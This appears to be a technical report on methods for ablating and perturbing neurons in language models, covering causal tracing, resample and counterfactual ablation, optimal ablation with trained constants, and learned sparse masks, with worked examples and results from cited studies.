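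For each task, they trained the embeddings of 127 soft prompts, which are artificial tokens, while keeping the model's weights fixed. They used each neuron's average activation on a soft prompt as a threshold, counting activations above it as predictions of one label and activations below it as predictions of the other. The neurons that predicted correctly most often over five rounds of training became the task's skill neurons. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, the best neuron alone was right 91.6% of the time, compared with 91.8% for the whole model.

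In the causal test, Wang and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the activations, starting with the most predictive neurons and working down the ranking. On all seven tasks, accuracy fell much further than when they disturbed neurons in random order. They plot the drops as curves and give no table of values. Accuracy also fell a lot when they used rankings from similar tasks. For example, on tweets labelled for sentiment, it fell more with the ranking from film reviews than with rankings from other types of task.

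The experiment's weak point is that it uses the same noise level, 0.1, for every neuron. Wang and colleagues chose this level so that the neurons "cannot function properly". A neuron whose activations have a standard deviation of 0.1 keeps at most half a bit, but one with a standard deviation of 1 can keep 3.3 bits and may function quite well. The comparison, which perturbs neurons in random order, also isn't matched to the skill neurons on the spread of their activations or on how strongly later layers respond to changes in them. The experiment therefore shows that the model is more sensitive to disturbance in predictive neurons than in random ones, but not how much of the harm comes from lost information.

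Two further results strengthen their case. In the top nine of the model's twelve layers, they mean-ablated all but the skill neurons, leaving only 2% of neurons active and fixing the rest at their average activations. Accuracy fell from 91.8% to 89.3% on SST-2 and from 76.8% to 70.0% on MNLI, a test of logical relations between sentences, and it rose by a point on one of the news topic tasks. They trained new soft prompts for the reduced model, so some of the accuracy may come from adaptation. They also repeated the noise test with neurons ranked by the selectivity index that Morcos and colleagues had used when they found selective units no more important than others. Adding noise in that order did no more damage than adding it in random order. The same noise test can therefore support opposite conclusions about whether "selective" neurons matter, depending on how the researcher defines selectivity.

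### Causal tracing: noise on the input

In causal tracing, the noise goes into the model's input, and the evidence comes from repairing the damage. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced the method to find where GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts. It takes three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researcher stores all its activations.
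2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings themselves. The model will usually get the answer wrong.
3. The restoration run uses the corrupted input again, but the researcher puts one stored activation back in its place and lets the later layers recompute.

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one hidden state (the residual stream at a single layer and position) recovered up to 8.7 points, with the largest recovery at layer 15, on the last token of the subject's name. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. When Meng and colleagues froze the MLPs at their corrupted values, restoring a hidden state in the lowest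 layers no longer had an effect. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve the fact while the model processes the end of the name.

This denoising test checks the sufficiency of whole layers or, for the MLP figures, several adjacent layers at once, so it doesn't identify any individual neuron.

It's also doubtful that the noise deletes the subject. By the formula above, noise at three standard deviations leaves at most 0.08 bits in each coordinate, but an embedding in GPT-2 XL has 1,600 coordinates, for a total of about 120 bits. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 50,000 takes fewer than 16. The coordinates are not independent, so the real total is lower, but it could be much lower and still be enough to identify the token. The noise may leave the name in the input in a form that the model never learned to use. That would fit an observation Heimersheim and Nanda pass on,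 that the model can still find the right answer with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used. Meng and colleagues report that their results hold under different noise settings.

### What changes when another subject replaces the noise

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda tested whether causal tracing gives the same result when the corrupted prompt is an ordinary sentence. They built 145 pairs of prompts by swapping the subject for a similar one of the same length, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. They then restored five adjacent MLP layers at a time in GPT-2 XL, at the last token of the subject.

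With noise, the restoration effect peaked clearly around layer 16, but with replaced tokens the peak hardly stood out, whether Zhang and Nanda measured probability or logit difference. Across the different numbers of adjacent layers they restored, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replaced tokens. Restoring several layers together inflates it further. With noise and probability as the measure, the joint effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the effects of restoring the same layers one by one. Zhang and Nanda don't dismiss the noise results as illusory, and for some arithmetic problems in another model, GPT-J, replaced tokens gave the sharper peak.

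Zhang and Nanda's evidence about the cause comes from the name-completion task, IOI, in GPT-2 small. Certain attention heads, the name movers, attend to the name that should come next and copy it to the output. On 500 ordinary prompts, they gave that name an average of 0.58 of their attention. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the repeated name with the other one, these heads worked as usual, with the names in swapped roles. When they added noise to the repeated name, the heads split their attention, 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. Restoring the earlier heads that normally steer the name movers brought the logit difference back to 1.04 after a replacement, where 1 is full recovery, but only to 0.49 after noise, so something besides the missing name was still wrong in the noisy run.

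Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and they tested models of at most 6 billion parameters. I find it persuasive for the name task, because the two corruptions changed the same token and only one left the heads working normally. It is weaker as an explanation of the factual-recall peak, where they made no such measurement.

The choice of corruption also affects which output measure will work. After a name replacement, the model gave the original answer an average probability of 0.03, so restoring a component that suppresses this answer could lower the probability by 0.03 at most. Measuring probability missed one head known to suppress the answer, although measuring logit difference detected it. After noise, the answer's probability was 0.13, so it could fall further. Noise lowered the answer's probability less than name replacement did, but it disturbed the name movers more.

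Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing tokens, and adding noise only when the tokens don't line up or there is no comparable substitute. Causal tracing with noise is still used. *Circuit-Diff* (2026), a study of how editing a fact changes a model's internal computation, reproduces it on Gemma-2-2B to help decide which layers to edit.

### A neuron can react to noise without affecting the output

Researchers have also used input noise to rank individual neurons, by how far their activations move when the input is disturbed. This ranks them by the wrong half of the causal chain. If noise shifts the input by $\varepsilon$, the part of the output change that passes through one neuron is approximately

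$$\Delta y \approx \frac{\partial y}{\partial a}\cdot\frac{\partial a}{\partial x}\cdot\varepsilon$$

The ranking measures only the middle factor. Suppose neuron A has an activation of $10x$ that later layers don't use, while neuron B has an activation of $0.1x$ and the output contains 20 times that activation. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to $x$ produces changes with a standard deviation of 10 in A and 0.1 in B. The output changes with a standard deviation of 2, entirely through B.

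To find out whether the output depends on a neuron's reaction to the noisy input, the researcher also has to intervene on the neuron. One way is to run the noisy input again with that neuron held at its value from the clean input, and measure how much the output recovers. Causal tracing does this for layers, and the same method would work for single neurons.

### Borrowing a value from another input

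Over many draws, the replacement values in resample ablation have the same average, spread and share of zeros as the neuron's own values, so a usually silent neuron stays silent in most draws. But resampling doesn't preserve the match between this neuron's value and those of the other neurons, which still respond to the current input.

Counterfactual ablation replaces a neuron's value with its value on a paired prompt. The two prompts share most of their tokens, so the substituted value conflicts less with the values of other neurons. Li and Janson point out that researchers have to devise the pairs by hand for each task, and that some behaviours may have no suitable partner prompt.

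The names for these methods are not standard. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Heimersheim and Nanda, and Miller and colleagues all use "resample ablation" for substituting a value from a corrupted or paired prompt, which this report calls counterfactual ablation. Comparing two studies therefore requires checking where each got its substitute value.

Since resampled values average out to the neuron's mean, it might seem that enough of them would give the same result as mean ablation. That is true only of linear readouts. Take the Colosseum neuron, with an activation of 3 on one prompt and 1 on the other, and suppose that a later layer computes the square of its activation:

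| | Colosseum prompt | Louvre prompt | Average readout | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 9 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Mean ablation | 4 | 4 | 4 | 17 |
| Resample ablation | 9 or 1 | 9 or 1 | 5 | 32 |

Averaging the activations and then squaring gives 4, while squaring first and then averaging gives 5. The difference of 1 is the neuron's variance, the same second-order term that appeared with added noise. Mean ablation therefore lowers the average readout even though the model did nothing unusual with the neuron. Resample ablation preserves the average but makes the largest errors on individual prompts, so a researcher who compared only the averages would conclude that it was harmless.

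The same thing happens if someone averages the logits over draws before computing a loss. In the original Colosseum example, this would turn the 0.76 nats of resample ablation into the 0.33 nats of mean ablation, because the logits are linear in the activation. Both numbers are legitimate, but they measure different things, so researchers should state which one they report.

Resampling also takes many draws. McGrath and colleagues used values from 15 other prompts for each ablation of a layer in a 7-billion-parameter model. The ablated layer's direct contribution to the answer averaged about zero across the 15, as intended, but it varied a great deal between single replacements. More draws will not remove the harm from false information. In Li and Janson's test on GPT-2 small, resampling agreed with counterfactual ablation about as closely as mean ablation did, but it typically did more damage.

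### Borrowed values in tests of single neurons

A small experiment in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows how much can depend on this choice. Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two lettered options, and looked for the 12 MLP neurons in two layers whose zero ablation hurt performance most. Setting all 12 to zero at the last token of the prompt cut the margin between the right and wrong letters by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers had no effect. The selected neurons' individual effects summed almost exactly to their joint effect, which also held for rephrased questions. On ten new questions, zeroing the same neurons cut the margin by 24%.

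Then Yavuz replaced the same neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions. The margin changed by 1% or less, and mean ablation gave the same result. The activations were typically around 2.5 and differed from their average over the other questions by only 0.12, so they carried almost no information about which capital was right. These neurons are a real example of the constant neuron described in the first section, and they passed every check except the one that used values from other questions. They might still signal that the text is a multiple-choice question about capitals, because every replacement value came from such a question and would have preserved that signal.

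Yavuz's selection method probably contributed. He shortlisted neurons partly by estimating the effect of zero ablation as the activation times the slope of the margin, $a \cdot \partial m/\partial a$. This estimate favours neurons with large activations, whether or not those activations vary. In a second experiment he replaced $a$ with the difference between a neuron's activations on two prompts, which gives a constant neuron a score of zero.

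That experiment used questions that need two steps, such as a riddle about *The Lion King* whose intermediate answer is Simba and whose final answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 neurons with their activations from a prompt that required only the first step. The model then preferred the intermediate answer (Simba in the example) in 10 of 11 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 10 of 11 for Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 for Gemma-3-1B. Replacing the activations of random neurons in the same way never had this effect.

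These neurons carry something that varies, but the control with borrowed values limits what we can conclude about it. Activations from an unrelated two-step question, which contain nothing about Simba, still removed 85% to 92% of the margin in a typical case, with wide uncertainty. Much of the effect is therefore disruption that any mismatched value would cause, and Yavuz doesn't claim that the neurons encode only the intermediate answer. I would want this control in any study that copies activations between prompts, since a control that uses random neurons can't detect this disruption.

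Replacing a neuron's activation with a value from another input can also do as much harm as setting it to zero. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) identifies "keystone" neurons, in attention projections as well as MLPs, whose removal makes a language model collapse. When the researchers fixed these neurons at their average activations from a response to a code-generation prompt, four scores that had ranged from 0.50 to 0.79 all dropped to 0. The collapse evidently doesn't depend on using zeros. But a fixed value for a whole response stops a neuron from varying between tokens, so this test is closer to mean ablation with a badly matched reference set than to resampling. It can't distinguish a neuron that the task needs from one that must simply change as the text goes on.

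The largest of these neuron-level tests comes from *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, which applies counterfactual ablation to six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Its 46 tasks cover language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, and each consists of paired prompts with different right answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each task, the researchers chose the 0.1% of MLP neurons with the highest score on an estimate like the one in Yavuz's second experiment. They gave these neurons their values from the partner prompt and measured accuracy on every other task. It fell by 25.9% on average on tasks from the same domain and by 2.5% on tasks from other domains:

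| Domain the neurons came from | Drop on other tasks in the domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The right-hand column alone makes the domains look more separate than they are. Counterfactual ablation changes only what differs between the two prompts of a pair. Suppose an arithmetic neuron is also necessary for a grammar task but has the same activation for "the key" and "the keys". Its value wouldn't change, so it would appear irrelevant to grammar. Zero and mean ablation don't have this limitation, and the researchers report similar results with both.

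## Optimal ablation: learning the least harmful constant

Researchers who use zero, mean or peak ablation choose a constant by a rule and don't usually check whether another constant would have done less harm. Li and Janson search for the constant that harms the model least, a method they call optimal ablation. They use it to find the best performance the model could have achieved on a task without the component.

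For a neuron, write $M(x)$ for the full model's prediction on prompt $x$, and $M(x, c)$ for its prediction when the neuron's activation is held at $c$. The ablation loss gap for the constant $c$ is

$$g(c) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(M(x,c),\,M(x)\big)\big]$$

The average runs over the task's prompts, and $\mathcal{L}$ is usually the KL divergence. The optimal constant has the smallest gap:

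$$a^* = \arg\min_c\, g(c)$$

The definition closely follows the question's wording. "The model" means all the weights stay fixed. "Without the component" means the replacement may not depend on the prompt. "Best" means only the least harmful such replacement counts.

Li and Janson score the ablated model against the full model's predictions rather than against correct answers. A correct answer is a single token, while a prediction gives a probability for every token and so provides more information per prompt. If they scored against correct answers, an ablated model could also score higher than the full model, since the full model may perform somewhat worse on this task so that it performs better on other text.

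### Training the constant

Li and Janson find the constant by stochastic gradient descent. They start from the task mean, the component's average over the task's prompts. They run the model on a small batch of prompts with the constant in place, calculate which small change to the constant would lower the loss, and make that change. They repeat this with new batches, using 10,000 in their larger experiments. The model stays frozen throughout.

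To ablate single components, they train one constant for each token position, pooling late positions as they do when computing averages. When they ablate many components at once, they train a single constant per component for all positions. For attention heads, they insert the constant before the head's output matrix, so it can only change the residual stream in directions the head can write to. A neuron's constant is restricted in the same way because it multiplies the neuron's output vector. It can still fall outside the range of activations the neuron produces, so it makes sense to report the constant's value as well as the gap.

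With one neuron and one constant for all positions, gradient descent is hardly necessary. A researcher can try fifty values, plot $g(c)$, and see how sharp the minimum is and whether there is a second one. Gradient descent starting from the mean could settle in the wrong minimum without anyone noticing.

### Why no total ablation has a smaller gap

The proof covers every method whose replacement $A$ is independent of the prompt, including methods that draw $A$ from a distribution.

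1. Consider only the runs in which the draw came out as $c$. The draw has nothing to do with the prompt, so the prompts in these runs are an ordinary sample from the task, and their average loss is $g(c)$.
2. The method's overall gap is therefore the average of $g(c)$ over the draws.
3. Every $g(c)$ is at least as large as $g(a^*)$, so their average is too.

For example, resample ablation sets the Colosseum neuron to 1 or 3 at random. Either value gives a gap of 0.76 nats, so the random draw does too. Holding the neuron at 2, the optimal constant, gives a gap of 0.33 nats.

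The first step fails if the replacement depends on the prompt. In the extreme case, a method could replace each activation with itself and have a gap of zero. Counterfactual ablation can have a smaller gap than optimal ablation because the paired prompt contains information about the current one.

The proof also explains why Li and Janson attribute any excess over the minimum to spoofing. Every total ablation withholds the same information, so the missing information can't cause the difference between two of them.

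Even the optimal gap can include harm from spoofing. It doesn't in the Colosseum example, because the ablated model gives each city 50%, which is the average of the full model's predictions and a sensible answer for a model that can't tell the prompts apart. But suppose a later layer works properly when it receives 1 or 3 and produces nonsense when it receives 2. Then every available constant either implies a particular city or disrupts that layer. Li and Janson acknowledge this limit for components that normally convey strong and exact information. I would treat the optimal gap as a ceiling on the harm from lost information.

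### The best constant depends on the loss

Suppose the output equals the activation of the usually silent neuron, which is 0 on 90% of inputs and 10 on the rest. The best constant under squared error is the mean, 1, but under absolute error it is the median, 0. Raising the constant slightly above 0 increases the absolute error on nine inputs for every one on which it reduces the error.

Minimizing KL divergence gives a third answer. Suppose the vocabulary has only two words, and the activation is the first word's lead over the second in logits. The full model then gives the two words equal probability on 90% of inputs and gives the first word a probability of almost 100% on the rest, so the first word's average probability is 55%. The best constant is 0.2, the lead that corresponds to this average probability.

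| Loss | Best constant | Loss at the best constant | Loss at 0 | Loss at the mean, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Absolute error | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.8 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.2 | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.139 |

A neuron's optimal constant therefore depends on the loss and the set of prompts. With KL divergence, zero is nearly as good as the optimum here, and the mean is twice as harmful.

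Li and Janson present their method as an extension of mean ablation to nonlinear models. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, derives a formula that shows how the best constant departs from the mean. The paper is about pruning, which makes a network smaller by removing units, and it treats each removed unit as one held at a constant. For a small change, replacing the activation $a_i$ on input $i$ with $c$ changes the loss by about

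$$s_i\,(c - a_i) + \tfrac{1}{2}h_i\,(c-a_i)^2$$

where $s_i$ is the slope of the loss at the real activation and $h_i$ is its curvature. Minimising the sum over inputs gives

$$c \approx \frac{\sum_i h_i a_i - \sum_i s_i}{\sum_i h_i}$$

If the loss has zero slope at the neuron's real value and the same curvature there on every input, this constant is the ordinary mean. With Li and Janson's loss, the slope is always zero, because the divergence from the full model's prediction is at its minimum when the neuron has its real value. If the curvature varies, the constant is a weighted average that favours inputs on which the prediction is more sensitive to the neuron.

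The approximation can fail when the changes are large. For the silent neuron with KL divergence, the formula gives a constant very close to 0, while the true optimum is 0.2. This happens because the model gives its answer a probability near 1 when the neuron fires, which makes the curvature there nearly zero. The error adds little to the loss in this case, so the formula may still be a better starting point for training than the mean.

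### The experiment on GPT-2 small

Li and Janson compared optimal ablation with other methods on IOI, the name-completion task, by ablating the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks of GPT-2 small one at a time. For each component, they divided the gap under optimal ablation by the gap under another method. The table gives the median of these ratios, the average gaps, and the rank correlations with counterfactual ablation.

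| Method | Average gap | Optimal gap as a share of this method's gap (median) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

If the excess is spoofing, it makes up about 89% of the zero-ablation gap and 67% of the mean-ablation gap for a typical component. The averages differ more than the medians do. Counterfactual ablation of a typical component does about as much harm as optimal ablation, but its average gap is more than eight times as large, so a few components must account for most of that difference.

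The correlation of 0.907 is good evidence only if counterfactual ablation is a good standard for comparison. Li and Janson consider it the best of the earlier methods, but their conference slides point out that it removes less information than optimal ablation and still causes a higher loss, so spoofing must contribute to its results too. The correlation shows that the two methods rank components similarly, but not which ranking is right where they differ.

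The ratios in the table may not apply to single neurons, because all of these units were larger. A head's constant has 64 numbers at each position and an MLP block's has 768, while a neuron's has only one. Training could therefore adjust many more values to improve on the mean than it could for a neuron.

Li and Janson also used a trained constant in causal tracing, in place of the noise that Meng and colleagues added to the subject of a factual prompt. They replaced the embeddings of the subject's tokens in GPT-2 XL with a constant trained to make the restored run as accurate as possible. On held-out prompts, the right answer's average probability was 30.6% in the clean run, 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the constant. The constant also localised the effect more sharply. With the constant, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, whereas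 no group of five attention layers recovered more than 20.2% with noise. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, recovery averaged 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise.

### A constant can favour the common answer

Suppose that nine out of ten prompts in the Colosseum example are about Rome. The optimal constant moves from 2 to 2.7, and the ablated model gives Rome a probability of 80% on every prompt. It gets 90% of the prompts right, and the gap is only 0.13 nats, although the neuron still determines every answer in the intact model. The constant favors Rome because Rome is the more common answer. On a balanced test set, the same constant gives 50% accuracy and a gap of 0.56 nats.

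Mean ablation has almost the same fault, with a constant of 2.8 and a gap of 0.13. Balancing the answers before computing either constant solves the problem for both. Like an average, a trained constant keeps whatever the task's prompts have in common, so Miller and colleagues' conclusion that the task can't be separated from the ablation method applies to trained constants too.

In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) kept 26 attention heads that an earlier study had identified as the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small and ablated the other heads. They then compared the circuit's choice between the two names with the full model's. With constants trained on KL divergence, the circuit matched nearly all of the model's correct choices but only 10.0% of its errors. With mean ablation, it matched 15.2% of the errors. With counterfactual ablation, it matched 40.6% of the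 errors but only 91.2% of the correct choices.

These errors are rare. In one of their test sets, the model made 225 errors on 26,000 prompts, so a loss averaged over all prompts barely reflects them. When Zhang and colleagues restored selected heads at particular positions under mean ablation, the circuit reproduced 75% of the errors, up from 14%, and agreement on correct choices fell by less than half a percentage point. The restored heads had carried information that the model used on those prompts, so the errors are not just noise. A neuron that matters only on unusual prompts could have a tiny optimal gap for the same reason, so researchers should report the gap separately for errors and other rare cases.

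Zhang and colleagues tested eight circuits across IOI and a task about Python documentation. Trained constants reproduced more of the model's errors than averages did in four circuits and fewer in the other four, so it would be unfair to blame training alone.

### Overfitting and joint replacement

A constant can also overfit the prompts used to train it. With a single prompt, the best constant is the neuron's own activation, and every neuron in the model has an optimal gap of zero. Training on more prompts reduces this overfitting, while using more constants per neuron increases it. The proof holds for the true average over the task, so a trained constant can do worse than the mean on new prompts. If it does, it has overfitted or the training has failed.

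The usual safeguard is to measure the gap on prompts not used in training. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, adds early stopping. It starts the constant at the task mean and trains it for up to 1,000 steps, checking the loss on a separate validation set every 50 steps. It stops when that loss has not improved for 150 steps and keeps the best constant so far. Gaps from *MIB* and from Li and Janson are not directly comparable, because *MIB* minimises the cross-entropy loss on the task's data while Li and Janson minimise divergence from the full model.

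Replacing many neurons together raises the more serious worry that the ablation can resemble a light form of fine-tuning. Holding a group of neurons in one layer at constants $c_j$ adds the fixed vector $\sum_j c_j w_j$ to the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons and the stream has 768 dimensions. With enough ablated neurons whose output vectors point in different directions, training can produce any fixed vector, including one that pushes the rest of the model towards the right answers.

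Li and Janson raise this possibility. They argue that constants only remove computation from the model, and they tested this on circuits made of randomly chosen connections. They kept 400 to 500 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections and ablated the rest. On IOI, random circuits had an average loss of 4.53 with mean ablation and 2.72 with trained constants. A circuit found by their search method had losses of 0.26 and 0.18. Trained constants therefore improved the random circuits, but their loss remained far above that of the circuit found by search.

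I find this reassuring about outright fabrication but less so about smaller distortions. The constants may have caused the fall from 4.53 to 2.72 by removing spoofing or by supplying help of their own, and we can't tell which from this experiment. Li and Janson also trained these constants for only 200 batches, though in a smaller check the random circuits improved little with more training.

They also concede that the constants may activate a mechanism the model doesn't normally use for the task. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because a model would waste capacity by keeping dormant duplicates. But the IOI circuit contains backup name mover heads, which take over copying names when researchers ablate the main ones. For groups of neurons, I would want a control in which random groups of the same size get constants learned with the same amount of training.

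### Use on single neurons

Optimal ablation could help test claims about individual neurons, but it has had little use for this so far. *MIB* trains constants to help search for circuits, and Zhang and colleagues use them to evaluate circuits. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* does study individual MLP neurons, but it cites Li and Janson without using their method. Its models have between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons each, so training a separate constant for every neuron would take hundreds of thousands of runs. Asiaee's formula could give approximate constants for a first pass, and researchers could then train constants only for the few neurons that a claim names.

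Asiaee's own experiments, on image networks, show that retraining a model after ablation can hide almost any difference between good and bad replacements. In a small vision transformer, every method of choosing which units to remove, including random choice, ended within 0.7 percentage points of the original accuracy after fine-tuning.

Li and Janson also suggest, but don't test, an extension that would suit neurons well. Instead of one constant, the researcher trains a small number of them and lets each input use whichever gives the lowest loss. This is no longer a total ablation, because the choice depends on the input. It instead tests whether the component conveys to the rest of the model only which of a few classes the input belongs to. The Colosseum neuron has a gap of 0.33 nats with one constant and zero with two constants (1 and 3), so on these prompts it works as a two-way switch.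 If two constants leave a large gap for a supposed French-text neuron, later layers must be using more than whether the text is French.

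## Learned masks and perturbations that search for the neurons that matter

Optimal ablation trains a replacement value for a neuron that the researcher has already picked. Other methods also learn which neurons to change and how strongly. Some look for the largest disturbance that leaves the model's behaviour intact, and count the neurons they had to leave alone as important. Others count neurons as important if they are part of the smallest disturbance that changes the behaviour.

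These two aims can give different answers about the same network. Suppose neurons A and B are both at +1 when a sentence has a plural subject and at −1 when it has a singular one, and the plural verb's logit exceeds the singular verb's by A + B. A search for the largest harmless disturbance can fix A at 0 on every sentence, because B alone still gives the right verb. It can't fix both, so it keeps one of them at random. A search for the smallest change that turns a plural verb into a singular one can set A to −3 and leave B alone. If values are limited to between −1 and 1, setting A to −1 only produces a tie, so the search has to change B as well. The number of neurons it identifies therefore depends on the allowed values.

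### Sparse masks with learned replacement values

De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, looked for the smallest set of neurons that controls a grammatical choice. They studied an LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older kind of language model that reads one word at a time and carries information forward in hidden states. They treated each of the 1,300 entries in those states, across two layers, as a neuron. Earlier researchers had zeroed such neurons one at a time, which misses effects that depend on several neurons together and may fail to switch a function off.

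The intervention changes unit $j$ from $h_j$ to

$$\hat h_j = (1-m_j)\,h_j + m_j\,b_j$$

The unit keeps its own value when the mask $m_j$ is 0 and takes the learned value $b_j$ when the mask is 1. This learned value is a constant, as in optimal ablation, but it is trained to change the answer rather than to do the least harm.

Training minimises the ratio of the probability of the verb form the model originally preferred to that of the other form. The intervention succeeds on a sentence when this ratio falls below 1. A penalty on the number of masked units keeps growing while that number exceeds a set limit. A second penalty, the KL divergence from the original model, averaged over all token positions, discourages side effects.

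There are about 118 billion ways to choose four units out of 1,300, so trying them all is hopeless. Gradient descent can't make the choice directly either, because a mask that is either 0 or 1 has no slope to follow. The Hard-Concrete gate solves this by making the mask random during training. For each gate, it draws a number $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes

$$s = \text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\ln u - \ln(1-u) + g}{\tau}\right), \qquad m = \min\big(1, \max(0,\ 1.2\,s - 0.1)\big)$$

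Training adjusts $g$, while the temperature $\tau$ stays fixed. The sigmoid keeps $s$ between 0 and 1, the next step stretches that range to run from −0.1 to 1.1, and the clipping turns everything outside 0 to 1 into an exact 0 or 1. These stretching limits, and a temperature of 2/3, come from Ahmad and colleagues, who use the same kind of gate. They give these probabilities:

| $g$ | Mask exactly 0 | In between | Mask exactly 1 |
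|---|---|---|---|
| −2.5 | 71% | 27% | 2% |
| 0 | 17% | 66% | 17% |
| 2.5 | 2% | 27% | 71% |

A gate can therefore close completely during training, while the in-between values supply a slope. The expected number of gates that are not at 0 is also a smooth function of the $g$ values, so it can go straight into the loss:

$$\sum_j \text{sigmoid}(g_j + 1.6)$$

After training, De Cao and colleagues round every gate to 0 or 1. A gate between 0 and 1 could behave differently once rounded, so they also limit how many such gates remain. Their search converged in half an hour. REINFORCE, an older method that learns from random trials, took at least seven times as long and found larger sets of neurons.

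They tested the method on two tasks. The first was verb agreement, with 11,000 training sentences and 1,000 held-out ones. The second was whether the model continues a sentence about a profession with "he" or "she", with 2,673 training sentences and 200 held-out ones. They intervened either at the subject alone or at every word before the one being predicted. The first two columns of results are from runs with the penalty on side effects.

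| Task and place | Predictions flipped | Units changed | Side effects (KL) with penalty | Side effects (KL) without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb number, subject only | 88.8% | 5.0 | 0.032 | 0.034 |
| Verb number, every word | 99.3% | 3.3 | 0.075 | 0.208 |
| Pronoun, subject only | 95.8% | 5.7 | 0.009 | 0.011 |
| Pronoun, every word | 100% | 3.3 | 0.075 | 0.104 |

About five units out of 1,300 are enough to control either choice. De Cao and colleagues conclude that these units play no other discernible role, partly because the penalty hardly changed accuracy or the number of units. But for verb number at every word, leaving out the penalty nearly tripled the side effects, so the units, or the values the search gives them, can evidently affect other predictions.

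The units were fairly stable. In 25 runs of the every-word search on verbs, units 79, 498 and 776 appeared every time, and three others appeared in 32% to 56% of runs. Two of the six, 776 and 988, match units that an earlier study had found by zeroing, but ten runs of the subject-only search found neither. De Cao and colleagues suggest that the units found at the subject start the model's memory of the subject's number, while others store it. If so, the list of "number neurons" depends on when the researcher intervenes as well as on the model.

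For unit 988, the search learned a value of 0.19 to produce a singular verb and −1.00 to produce a plural one. Zero is close to the singular value, so zero ablation of this unit may push the model towards the singular.

Other learned values are harder to interpret. The pronoun search chose unit 288 in all ten subject-only runs, but set it to −1.00 for "he" and −0.89 for "she". A unit set to nearly the same value for both answers can't distinguish them, although it may help the other units take effect. An LSTM's hidden values always lie between −1 and 1, and all but three of the 32 values learned in the subject-only searches have magnitudes above 0.8. The search mostly pushed units close to their limits, which is a much stronger intervention than giving them the values they have on an ordinary sentence with the other answer.

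### Noise levels set by an optimiser

Searches for the largest harmless disturbance usually learn amounts of noise. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Deep and Unified Understanding of Deep Neural Models in NLP*, add noise to each word's embedding and learn how much of it a hidden state tolerates. With constants gathered into $c$, their loss is

$$-\sum_i \ln \sigma_i + c\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Phi(x+\varepsilon) - \Phi(x)\rVert^2$$

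Here $\Phi(x)$ is the hidden state and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the noise on word $i$. The first term rewards noise, and the second penalises changes to the hidden state.

If the hidden state is a sum of the embeddings with weights $w_i$, the best noise level is proportional to $1/|w_i|$. A word with ten times the weight gets a tenth of the noise, which corresponds to 3.3 more bits of information per coordinate. *Explaining Knowledge Distillation by Quantifying the Knowledge* (2020) uses a related formulation for images. It measures how uncertain the pixels can be while a layer's features stay within a fixed distance of their original values.

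Guan and colleagues trained an LSTM to reverse short strings of letters. The noise levels showed that its last hidden layer mainly held the output letters it had just received and the part of the input it needed to produce the next one. The same method could test a single neuron by requiring only that neuron's activation to stay the same. This would show which words the neuron responds to, but not whether the model uses that response, because the loss doesn't include the model's output.

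Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, put the noise inside the network and judge it by the output. They worked with two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and replaced each activation $r$ in one layer with

$$z = \lambda r + (1-\lambda)\,\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a random number with the activation's usual mean and variance. At $\lambda = 1$ the activation passes unchanged, and at $\lambda = 0$ noise replaces it entirely. Fading out the signal while adding noise avoids the extreme values that large added noise produces. It doesn't keep the spread constant, though. With $\lambda$ fixed at 0.5, the standard deviation falls to 71% of normal.

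The search minimises the classification loss plus $\beta$ times an estimate of the information that gets through. The estimate is an upper bound, so for a normally distributed activation at $\lambda = 0.5$ it gives 0.64 bits when the true amount is 0.5. If the estimate is zero for some part of an image and the classifier still gives the right answer, that part was not necessary.

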